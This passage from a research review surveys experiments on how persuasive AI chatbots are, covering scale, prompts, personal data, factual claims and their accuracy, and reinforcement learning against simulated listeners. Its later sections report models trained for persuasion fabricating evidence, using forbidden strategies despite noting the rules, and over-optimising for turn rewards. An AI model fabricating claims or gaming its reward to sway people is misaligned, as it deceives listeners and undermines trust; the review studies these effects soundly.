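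Another pair of models in the data separates the effect of post-training from that of scale more clearly, because both have the same number of parameters and the same amount of initial training. Both are versions of Qwen1.5-72B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. One received the researchers' own general post-training, and the other is Alibaba's finished chat model. The first moved people by 6.26 pp (5.13 to 7.38) and the second by 8.68 pp (7.57 to 9.78). Alibaba's post-training thus added about 2.4 pp over the researchers' simpler version, roughly what the reward model added to the Llama models.

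Alibaba offers its chat model for download, so an operator could have had that gain without any persuasion post-training. The gain also makes the reward model's results on the Llamas harder to interpret, because those Llamas had only the researchers' simple general training. The UK experiments didn't test whether the reward model would have added as much to the chat models that Meta releases.

### Personal data

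Many people fear that a chatbot could use what it knows about someone to find the argument most likely to work on that person. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

- putting the participant's starting opinion and written reasons into the prompt;
- fine-tuning on dialogues that came with such information;
- giving the reward model the same information, along with demographic and political details.

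Across all methods and studies, personal data added 0.43 pp (0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 pp, a relative gain of 5%. The largest single estimate, 0.94 pp (0.06 to 1.81), came from the fine-tuned Llama models with a personalised reward model. On the line fitted to all 17 models, the average gain from personal data is slightly smaller than the gain from doubling compute, so scale and personal data differ considerably, although the abstract groups them as the two weaker factors.

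Personalisation can help only if different people respond to different arguments. If the same facts persuade a pensioner and a student, tailoring the message to each adds little. The researchers interpret the small effect they estimated as evidence that such differences are modest.

However, the comparison group also got replies suited to them. Every participant talked with the chatbot for several turns, and if someone mentioned a worry about the countryside, the chatbot could address it without a profile. The extra data added 0.43 pp to the effect of an ordinary conversation. That figure may not apply to single messages, where the recipient can't reply, or to richer information, such as years of someone's private messages.

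### All the methods together

The researchers also estimated how much an operator could change opinions by combining the best model, prompt, post-training and use of personal data. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the change in opinion in each conversation from these features. Each prediction came from a forest fitted to other conversations. They then took the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and calculated how much those listeners' opinions had actually changed relative to the control group.

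The estimated effect was 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for the average conversation. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, it was 26.1 pp, up from 15.2 pp. Because the researchers selected conversations by their predicted effect rather than the listener's own rating, the estimate avoids most of the chance variation that distorted the selection of dialogues for fine-tuning. It is still uncertain by about 1.5 pp in either direction because it is based on only 500 listeners. The figure for initial opponents is less precise because it uses only some of those listeners.

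Most of the increase probably comes from the model and the prompt. In study 3, GPT-4.5 reached 15.5 pp with the information prompt and the March 2025 GPT-4o 15.4 pp, averaged over conversations with and without the reward model and personal data. All the other methods together could hardly have added much more. Reaching 15.9 pp also required a large closed model, so that figure doesn't describe what someone could do with a small open one.

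### Models released since May 2025

Later models still persuade people, but there is no clear sign that they are much more persuasive. The three opinion studies in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* used six models in total, though not all in every study, and gave each the information prompt. The AI moved opinions by 13.9 pp on the same kind of 0–100 scale in the first two studies, held mostly in late 2025, and by about 12.8 pp in the third, held in spring 2026. Both figures are lower than GPT-4.5's 15.5 pp, but these studies covered only ten issues, so the comparison can't show whether models improved or got worse.

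When the same researchers limited the AI to messages about as long as a human debater's, sent at a debater's speed, its effect fell by 4.2 pp (2.8 to 5.5). That drop is larger than the gain the UK scaling line predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute.

Chen and colleagues found much the same ranking by company in both of their experiments, with Claude first, GPT and Gemini in the middle, and Grok usually last. On the minimum wage in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people who agreed with its side by 16.7 percentage points, and Grok 4 raised it by 10.7. In the UK experiments, Grok-3 had the highest estimated compute of any model, but GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 GPT-4o were both more persuasive. This is more evidence that a company's tuning can matter more than scale, although neither experiment could separate the two.

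Both of Chen and colleagues' experiments included Grok 4, which allows a rough comparison between model generations. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew from 3.2 points with Sonnet 4 to 6.0 with Sonnet 4.5. Gemini's lead grew from 1.4 to 2.9 points, and GPT went from 1.0 point behind to 3.8 ahead. All three changes suggest that newer models are more persuasive. But each change has a standard error of around 2.5 points, all three depend on the same Grok results, and the chatbots argued only one side in the first experiment and both sides in the second.

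More capable models seem to be more persuasive. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a risk report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes experiments on nine controversial topics in which they were much more successful at changing people's opinions. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did especially well. But companies make models more capable through post-training as well as by making them larger. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent effect of the choice of model across earlier experiments, but it included too few studies to rule one out.

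Model size appears to matter less in experiments with simulated listeners than in experiments with people. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that making a model's reasoning available raised its success at persuading other models by an average of 21 percentage points, while greater size added little. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), increasing the persuader from 1.8 to 14 billion parameters within the Qwen1.5 family brought only marginal gains and sometimes small losses. But in the UK experiments, Qwen1.5 models of the same two sizes moved people by 1.68 and 4.89 percentage points. The post-training differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but a developer who relied on the simulation could have missed a nearly threefold difference in the effect on people.

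None of these newer experiments varied compute while holding post-training constant, so the ten open models from study 1 remain the best evidence on scale. In October 2026, Linch wrote in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that it was surprisingly hard to know how persuasive AI systems were then, or even three months earlier.

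## The role of factual claims and the loss of accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues explain much of what worked in the UK experiments by proposing that a method makes a chatbot more persuasive to the extent that it makes the chatbot state more checkable claims. They call the number of such claims in a conversation its information density. For example, "A tenth of this green belt is derelict" would count towards it, but "every family deserves a home" would not. The explanation fits the success of the information prompt and, at first sight, that of the reward model. However, the conversations with the most claims tended to be the least accurate.

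### Counting and checking the claims

GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the chatbots' 668,823 messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, a lenient standard that 81% met.

Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 messages and scored the messages for accuracy. Their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, and their accuracy scores at 0.84. The researchers had chosen messages spread evenly from none to ten claims and from wholly false to wholly true, which tends to produce higher correlations than a random sample would. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which made far fewer claims than the newer models.

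A correlation doesn't show whether the automated checker was too harsh or too generous overall, and its standard may have changed between studies. With prompts other than the information prompt, GPT-4.5's claims were 70% accurate in study 2 and 82% accurate in study 3, on the same set of issues. The accuracy of the August 2024 GPT-4o's claims rose from 82% to 90%. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies.

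### What the number of claims explains

Across the eight prompts, the correlation between the average number of claims and persuasion was 0.77. With so few prompts, the 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be anything from very weak to almost perfect. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 percentage points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). This second interval may be too narrow, because the published output lists no term for other differences between the prompts. If the model had no such term, it treated every departure from the fitted line as sampling error.

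The researchers also estimated how much of the variation between conditions the number of claims could account for. A condition is one combination of study, model, training method, prompt and use of personal data. They predicted the average number of claims in each condition and added that prediction to a regression of listeners' final opinions. They then added a direct prediction of each condition's average opinion change, to find the most that knowing the condition could contribute. If R² is the share of variance that a regression explains,

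share due to claims = (R² with claims − R² without) ÷ (R² with both predictions − R² without).

The result was 44% across all conditions and 75% for the company-tuned models. These are shares of the differences between conditions, not of all the variation in listeners' opinions.

The computer randomized the prompts but not the number of claims. A prompt that adds claims also changes the tone, the length of the replies and how soon the arguing starts, and any of these could change opinions. Study 3 shows how inaccurate predictions based on the number of claims can be. The table compares each prompt's actual gain over the plain instruction with the gain predicted at 0.30 pp per claim.

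| Prompt, study 3 | Claims per conversation | Predicted gain (pp) | Actual gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 21.8 | +5.2 | +2.8 |
| Debate | 12.8 | +2.5 | +1.2 |
| Mix | 12.4 | +2.4 | +1.9 |
| Social norms | 12.0 | +2.3 | −0.9 |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Plain instruction | 4.3 | – | – |
| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | −0.6 | −3.5 |
| Moral reframing | 2.1 | −0.7 | −1.8 |

Overall, more claims went with more persuasion, even when the information prompt is excluded. But the social norms prompt produced nearly three times as many claims as the plain instruction and was less persuasive. It also produced almost as many as the debate prompt, which was 2.1 pp more persuasive, a difference of more than four standard errors. Perhaps the kind of claim matters. A chatbot using social norms makes checkable claims about who supports a policy, but not about what the policy would do.

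In study 3, the information prompt also increased persuasion by only about half as much as predicted, which suggests that extra claims matter less when a conversation already has many. In the second conversation of study 1, the prompt raised the number of claims from 1.6 to 8.0 and persuasion by 2.65 pp. In study 3, it raised the number of claims from 4.3 to 21.8 and persuasion by 2.81 pp. Claims increased about fivefold in both cases, and the gains in persuasion were nearly the same. On these figures, each doubling of claims corresponded to a gain of a little over 1 pp, although the other two sets of conversations fit this pattern less closely.

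Extra claims explain the reward model's effect less well. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models, which at 0.30 pp each would account for about 0.35 pp of the 2.32 pp gain. For the company-tuned models in study 3, 0.32 extra claims would account for about 0.1 of the 0.8 pp gain. Roughly 85% of the reward model's benefit must therefore have come from something else, such as better-chosen claims or replies that addressed the listener's own worry.

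Grok-3 made the most claims of any model in study 3 but was not the most persuasive. With the information prompt, it made 35 claims per conversation and moved opinions by 11.8 pp, while GPT-4.5 made 22 and moved them by 15.5 pp. Listeners' ratings of how informative the conversation was matched persuasion more closely than the claim counts did, at 75 out of 100 for Grok-3 and 79 for GPT-4.5. Across prompts, these ratings correlated with persuasion at 0.90 (0.55 to 1.00). Persuasion may therefore depend more on how much information listeners take in than on how many claims the chatbot makes. However, people who were persuaded may rate everything about the conversation more highly, which weakens this evidence.

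### Taking the facts away

In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues varied the information a chatbot used to argue for one of the two main candidates in a national election. They instructed the chatbot to be positive, respectful and fact-based. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), it moved opposition voters by about 10 percentage points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles.

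When the researchers barred the chatbot from using facts in some conversations, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. If the Polish figure applies to the ten-point effect, about two points remained.

This is better evidence than a correlation between prompts, since the researchers deliberately changed the use of facts. But it doesn't completely isolate the effect of facts because, as Chen and colleagues object, banning them could make a chatbot worse at conversation in general.

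### Experts against an AI held to human speed

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, limited how much an AI could say but kept its instructions to use facts. (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* is another version of the paper.) The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners between October 2025 and May 2026. Three concerned ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy. Listeners did not know whether they were typing to a person or an AI, and a typical conversation lasted seven turns and 14 minutes.

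The human persuaders were unusually good and had strong incentives. The selected laypeople were the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a four-round tournament. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

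| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching took two four-hour sessions. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt, and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 percentage points (−0.5 to 2.5), which could easily be due to chance. No individual human persuader was reliably better than the AI.

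The researchers then slowed the AI down. It had been writing replies of 294 words almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The constrained version waited 92 seconds on average and aimed for 51 words. Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the limit every day by the formula

new limit = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p),

where E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the data already collected. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the data, its next limit would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words. Early excess leads to a stricter limit later, and the overall average ends up near the debaters'.

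The constrained AI tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 pp (−1.7 to 1.6). Its effect fell by 4.2 pp as its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Listeners' ratings of how much they had learned and of how strong the arguments were each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by only 6 or 7. The full-speed AI's lead over humans was also larger among listeners who knew little about the issue (7.0 pp) than among those who knew more (5.4 pp), as one would expect if it persuades by telling people things they didn't know.

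This is good evidence that the speed and volume of an AI's output give it much of its advantage. It is weaker evidence about the role of claims, because the constraint changed speed, length and the number of claims together. A shorter reply also has less room for explanation, and a listener who waits a minute and a half may lose interest. An experiment that varied only the number of claims, with length and speed held constant, would isolate the effect of the number of claims.

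The number of claims doesn't explain the tie between the debaters and the constrained AI either. The debaters' increase of 1.6 claims was a 54% rise, so they must have gone from about three claims per conversation to between four and five. The constrained AI made about twelve and was no more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared humans and AI at the same number of claims, humans were an estimated 1.4 pp more persuasive (−0.1 to 3.0). The debaters seem to have persuaded people more with each claim.

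In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the AI researcher Jillian Fisher calls it an open question why using facts makes chatbots more persuasive but not human persuaders. The 2026 experiments suggest the difference is smaller, because the human groups that made more claims were also more persuasive. However, there were only four human groups, and coaching the debaters to use more facts did not clearly make them more persuasive.

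The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Listeners talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers, or with an AI about a neutral subject, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. Claude had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

Compared with the neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence (11.3 to 23.1) and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence (0.0 to 12.8). The difference of 10.8 pence (6.4 to 15.1) is clear, but the claim that the AI was nearly three times as effective is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could have been close to zero. The AI persuaded more people to give something, by 6 percentage points, and those who gave also gave more.

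The donation experiment doesn't test whether facts were responsible, since every AI conversation used the same factual strategy at full speed. Listeners also rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven of the measured ways a conversation could lead to a donation. Its biggest lead was in helping people make a concrete plan to donate, which the instructions had not mentioned. In the same group's earlier research on political action, information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to act, so the best information for changing behaviour may be narrower than the best information for changing opinions.

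### More claims, fewer of them accurate

In study 3 of the UK experiments, the information prompt made every model less accurate, and the loss was greatest for the models that added the most claims.

| Model | Claims, other prompts | Claims, information prompt | Accurate, other prompts | Accurate, information prompt | Accurate share of the added claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 | 10.9 | 90% | 84% | about 82% |
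| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 | 22.3 | 82% | 72% | about 66% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 | 27.8 | 78% | 62% | about 54% |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 | 35.3 | 73% | 45% | about 28% |

The last column is an estimate from the other four. The March 2025 GPT-4o made about 9.4 × 0.78 = 7.3 accurate claims per conversation with other prompts and 27.8 × 0.62 = 17.2 with the information prompt. The information prompt added about 18 claims per conversation, of which about 10 were accurate, and inaccurate claims rose from about two to more than ten.

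A plausible reason is that models run out of good facts. They are prompted to give strong evidence that the listener is unlikely to know, and on most issues they have a limited stock of it. A model that keeps making claims after that will produce figures that only sound right. This would explain why the added claims were less accurate than the ones the same model made anyway, but the experiments did not compare early claims with late ones.

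Training produced smaller changes. The reward model lowered the accurate share of the Llama models' claims by 2.2 percentage points. It did not penalize false claims, so it could select a draft with an invented statistic as easily as one with a real statistic. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.9 points. Part of that increase, probably a point or two, may have come from the study's design, because some of the ordinary models received the information prompt and the fine-tuned models never did.

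OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. The share of inaccurate claims was also about 13 points higher for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-3.5, a model more than two years older.

In the 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, 30.0% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% in the average conversation. Those 500 conversations also contained more claims, with an average of 22.5 rather than 5.6, so a listener encountered nearly seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

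In all three countries Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents. This happened even though the chatbots had explicit instructions to be truthful, according to a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025). Such instructions evidently aren't enough, presumably because a model can't leave out claims it doesn't recognise as false.

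### Whether the false claims did any persuading

Accuracy could fall because false claims persuade people, or because a model that makes many claims gets more of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Their main evidence comes from study 2, where they told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information in some conversations. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points but did not significantly change persuasion (−0.73 pp, p = .157).

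The result shows that an operator gains nothing by adding this instruction. It is much weaker evidence on whether falsehoods persuade, because the instruction barely changed how many false claims the model made. Conversations with the information prompt in study 2 contained about nine claims on average. If the Llama model made a similar number, a 2.5-point increase is about 0.2 additional false claims per conversation. Even if each added 0.30 pp, the total effect would be about 0.07 pp, far too small for the experiment to detect.

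The researchers also compared all their conditions. After adjusting for the total number of claims, they found that conditions with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive. However, the number of inaccurate claims rises with the total, so their effects are hard to separate. The comparison also tests whether false claims persuade better than true ones. If both work equally well, inaccurate claims would show no extra benefit but would still account for part of the chatbot's effect. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain notes that neither the *Science* article nor the one by Lin and colleagues claims that inaccurate information is more persuasive, only that inaccuracy and persuasiveness tend to increase together.

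Grok-3's results give some support to the by-product explanation. With the information prompt, it made about 19 inaccurate claims per conversation, far more than any other model in study 3, but it was less persuasive than GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 GPT-4o. In the American election experiment, the chatbot for Donald Trump was less accurate than the chatbot for Kamala Harris and also moved opponents less (1.5 or 2.3 points in different accounts, against 3.9). Neither comparison isolates the effect of accuracy, because the models differ in many other ways, as do the two groups of voters.

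Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, however, found that single written arguments persuaded people most when models were allowed to make up evidence. A model that is free to invent can produce a statistic that fits its argument exactly. Study 2 may have missed this effect because its model either invented little or already made so many errors that the instruction made no difference. Training that rewards persuasive fabrication could have a larger effect than one line in a prompt.

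*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared how well people and language models argued for true and false claims. In its fourth experiment, human persuaders did significantly better when they argued for the truth, while the language models gained no significant advantage from doing so. One explanation the paper suggests is that people find it difficult to argue for something they know is false. If models don't have this difficulty, listeners lose one of their usual protections against false claims.

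### Whether a chatbot could be both persuasive and accurate

In these experiments, greater persuasiveness did not always come with lower accuracy. Among the open models with identical post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. With the information prompt, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 GPT-4o were equally persuasive, at about 15.5 pp, but 72% of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate, compared with 62% of GPT-4o's. In study 3, the reward model made the company-tuned models 0.8 pp more persuasive with no clear loss of accuracy (−0.3 points, interval −1.1 to 0.5). In the 2026 experiments, some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, although others were far less accurate.

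An operator who cared about accuracy could check each reply before sending it. If a filter removed all ten or so inaccurate claims from a conversation with the March 2025 GPT-4o without replacing them, this would reduce the chatbot's effect by about 3 pp, at 0.30 pp per claim. If proportional changes in the number of claims matter instead, at a little over 1 pp per doubling, the reduction from going from 28 claims to 17 would be less than 1 pp. The remaining effect would be between 12 and 14.5 pp, at least as large as the same model achieved with other prompts.

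Best-of-n selection could include the same check. If half of twelve drafts failed it, the reward model would choose among six, and the expected maximum in the earlier formula would fall from 1.63 to 1.27. The system would keep nearly 80% of its gain if the inaccurate drafts were no more persuasive than the rest. None of the UK experiments tested this, and the result would depend on a fact-checker that can catch plausible errors during a conversation.

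A chatbot with such a filter could still be one-sided. The fact-checkers in these experiments rated each claim separately, so a chatbot could score 100% for accuracy by listing the true advantages of building on the green belt and never mentioning flooding or lost farmland.

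## Training against simulated listeners

The UK experiments did not test reinforcement learning. Researchers who have tried it for persuasion have mostly used simulated listeners instead of people. In these simulations, small open-weight models became considerably more persuasive, and some of them learned to invent evidence. There is much less evidence on whether the gains carry over to people.

### Why a model plays the listener

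In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot with 4 billion parameters. Their best version came after 60 rounds of 64 dialogues, or 3,840 in all. If each dialogue took nine minutes, the average in the UK experiments, human listeners would have spent 576 hours talking to the chatbot. A research group could afford to pay for that time, but it would have to recruit people 60 separate times, because each round uses the chatbot that the previous round produced. With simulated listeners, the dialogues within each round run in parallel, and a researcher who finds a mistake in the set-up can run everything again.

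Simulated listeners also make dialogues easier to compare. A person who repeats a conversation remembers the earlier ones, and different people vary in stubbornness and mood. In the UK experiments, such individual differences were far larger than the differences between arguments. A simulated listener can start each dialogue with the same opinion and no memory of the others, so if two dialogues end differently, the cause is either what the chatbot wrote or randomness in the listener's replies.

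### One round of training

A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Suppose a chatbot argues for building on the green belt, and the simulated listener starts with a belief of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, that this is a good idea. The chatbot holds four separate dialogues with that listener. After each one, the listener reports its belief again, and the score is the final belief minus the starting belief. Say the four shifts are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The software converts each into a relative score:

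relative score = (shift − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

The average score is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so the relative scores are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training then makes the chatbot's words in the fourth dialogue more likely and its words in the first less likely, and leaves the other two nearly unchanged. Another term in the calculation usually keeps the model close to its original version, so that it doesn't drift into strange text. The next round starts with different cases.

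Comparing dialogues within a group removes the effect of an easily persuaded listener. If such a listener had moved 0.1 further in all four dialogues, the relative scores would be the same. However, dividing by the standard deviation hides how large the differences were. Shifts of 0.38, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.42 give exactly the same relative scores, although such small differences could easily be chance.

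Every word in a dialogue also receives the same score. If the fourth dialogue contains a good point about empty car parks and an invented statistic, training reinforces both.

### What small models gained

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on about 2,700 claims from collections of human arguments and debates. Llama-3.1-8B played the listener and chose one of seven positions from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The trained model's score depended on how far that position moved. The table gives the average movement on this scale after three rounds of conversation, including for two listeners not used in training.

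| Listener | Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | Llama-3.2-3B after GRPO | DeepSeek-R1, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.58 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1.06 |

Training nearly doubled the small model's effect on the listener it had practised with, but closed only about a sixth of the gap to DeepSeek-R1, a far larger open-weight model that Cheng and You had not trained to persuade. Llama-3.1-8B without persuasion training also moved the same listener slightly more than the trained model did, by 0.42. The trained model's gains with the two new listeners suggest that what it learned was not specific to one listener, although the gain of 0.07 with Qwen is small and might be chance. The trained model moved the Llama listener by just 0.03 when it had a single message instead of three rounds.

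A score at the end of a long dialogue gives little guidance on which turns mattered, so Liu and colleagues also scored each turn. Their listener, Qwen3-14B, had a hidden reason for resisting, such as a dislike of being pressured. After each of the listener's replies, the software made a temporary copy of it and asked the copy three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the approach was persuasive, and whether it felt more open than before. For each question, the software took the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The average of the three is a belief score B between −1 and 1, and

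turn reward = (B after the turn − B before it) ÷ 2.

Suppose B goes from −0.9 to −0.3, then to −0.4, and finally to 0.5. The three turn rewards are 0.30, −0.05 and 0.45. Each turn gets credit for its own reward and all later ones, so the totals are 0.70, 0.40 and 0.45. A question that slightly irritates the listener but prepares a successful argument can still earn credit. The software compares these rewards with the group's average and combines them with an outcome score, which ranges from +3 for full acceptance to −3 for rejection. A judge model's rating of the persuader's strategy adjusts the outcome score.

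Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way and tested it on 120 scenarios about health, money, work, education and relationships. The listener fully accepted the proposal in 52.5% of them. The same training without turn rewards reached 35.8%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the models that were only prompted, reached 25.8%. With 120 scenarios, the 16.7-point gap between the two trained models has a margin of error of about 12 points. The results for each training run also come from the saved version that scored best on these same scenarios, which tends to inflate them. Most of the improvement came from dialogues that would otherwise have ended without a decision, but outright rejections also rose, from about 4% to 9%.

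When the researchers doubled the weight on the turn rewards, full acceptance fell to 30.0%, even though the listener's final belief score was just as high. The chatbot had over-optimised for the turn rewards, learning to make the listener answer the three questions favourably without getting it to agree.

### Invented evidence

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used records of criminal trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B played the prosecutor, who received a fixed list of evidence and made three arguments. An auditing model could use the list to check whether each claim had a basis in the case. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played a sceptical juror who began with a 10% belief in the defendant's guilt. The researchers trained the prosecutor on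 1,121 trials and tested it on another 100. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's score depended only on how far the juror's belief moved.

The juror's belief in guilt started at 0.1, so the largest possible shift was 0.9. Before training, Qwen3-4B shifted that belief by 0.49 on average and Qwen3-8B by 0.37. After 100 training steps, both prosecutor models shifted it by an average of 0.86, to 0.96.

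They did this partly by fabricating claims, which rose from about one per trial to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag, the trained Qwen3-4B cited a handwritten note and surveillance video from a pub. Neither was in the evidence, and the court's records end decades before such video existed. The trained models told the juror more often what probability of guilt to assign. They also fabricated more in two tasks outside their training, in which they played a house seller and a nutritionist.

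Some of these fabrications may not have been deliberate. Wei and colleagues took fabricated claims about the case from different stages of training and asked the models whether each was true. The longer a model had trained, the more often it accepted a fabricated claim as true. Models also made more errors when asked in the middle of playing the prosecutor than when asked separately.

The set-up made fabrication unusually effective. The juror was told that whatever evidence the prosecutor revealed "is always true", and the sceptical juror was also told to demand specific, well-supported proof. An invented document satisfied both instructions. A real juror could ask to see the note, and a defence lawyer certainly would. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn through training to exploit a listener's inability to check claims, but the sixfold increase can't be assumed to hold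 for chatbots trained against people who can look things up. The juror's scepticism also increased fabrication. The smaller model fabricated in nearly all trials after training against the sceptical juror, but in 73% after training against a neutral juror who started at 0.5.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found smaller and less consistent effects with a gentler form of training. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts, with instructions to stay faithful to a source text. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters who chose between the two texts, and the model then learned to imitate the winner. In a second version, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. The trained models won up to 57.5% of contests against their original versions, where 50% would be a tie.

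The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* reports 14.0% more deceptive marketing and 188.6% more disinformation on social media. Both are relative increases from low starting points. The share of Llama's sales pitches that an auditing model flagged as misleading rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more per thousand pitches. The share of Qwen's posts containing figures absent from the source rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In Llama's posts, the same kind of disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

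El and Zou repeated the training with an audience described by age, education and income instead of by short biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist language increased again, but disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average. Competing for an audience can evidently make a model less truthful, but the size of the effect depends on the model, the task and the simulated audience.

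### What the remedies cost

Wei and colleagues first gave the prosecutor a list of 31 acceptable strategies and 11 forbidden ones, including fabrication, threats and misstating the burden of proof. Before any reinforcement learning, this list reduced the number of forbidden strategies used per trial by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one. Fine-tuning on honest dialogues written by GPT-5.4-mini reduced it by 45% and 16%, respectively. Most of this benefit disappeared once the researchers began rewarding the prosecutor only for how far it shifted the juror. In some cases, the model correctly noted in its written reasoning which strategies were forbidden, then used them in its argument anyway.

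A penalty in the score worked better. The auditing model checked each dialogue, and

score = belief shift − 0.3 × number of forbidden strategies used.

In the earlier example of four dialogues, suppose the one with a shift of 0.6 contained an invented witness and the others were clean. The penalty reduces its score to 0.3, so the four scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, and the relative scores are −1.51, +0.90, +0.90 and −0.30. Training now slightly discourages the dialogue with the invented witness, which it would have reinforced most strongly without the penalty.

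Training for 200 steps with the list of rules and this penalty reduced forbidden strategies by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. The reductions were 72% and 60% when the models first learned from GPT-5.4-mini's honest dialogues. The juror's belief shift still increased by 31% and 49% with the rules and penalty, compared with 76% and 132% after training on the outcome alone. This comparison is approximate because the prompts and the length of training differed, but the smaller gain in persuasiveness gives an operator who cares only about results a clear reason to leave out the safeguards.

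The penalty reduced threats and pressure more than it reduced fabrication and distortion. This may be because it counts each forbidden strategy only once per dialogue, so a prosecutor who has already invented one witness receives no further penalty for inventing five more. A penalty for each false claim would remove this loophole, though Wei and colleagues did not report testing one. They checked the auditing model against human readers on 30 dialogues, some from penalised models, and the two agreed on 95% of verdicts.

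Teaching the model to recognise fabrications did little to stop it from making them when they raised its score. After extra training on true and false statements about the cases, the prosecutor could spot invented evidence almost perfectly, but it still used nearly as many forbidden strategies as before.

### How closely simulated listeners resemble people

Simulated listeners differ so much that they can't all resemble people. In Cheng and You's experiments, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model moved the Mistral listener by 1.34 points, more than DeepSeek-R1 moved the Llama listener, so the choice of listener mattered more than the difference between a very small persuader and a very large one. Liu and colleagues' trained model won full acceptance from as few as 45% or as many as 75% of listeners, depending on which of three models played them.

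Cheng and You asked 45 people to read transcripts of dialogues with the Llama listener, who generally found the direction and size of its opinion changes reasonable. This check is useful for catching absurd behaviour, but readers might find a change plausible without changing their own minds after the same argument.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared simulated listeners with people more directly in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. People talked with GPT-5 and reported their belief after each of its messages. About half barely changed their belief. The others changed theirs substantially early on, then went part of the way back to their original belief.

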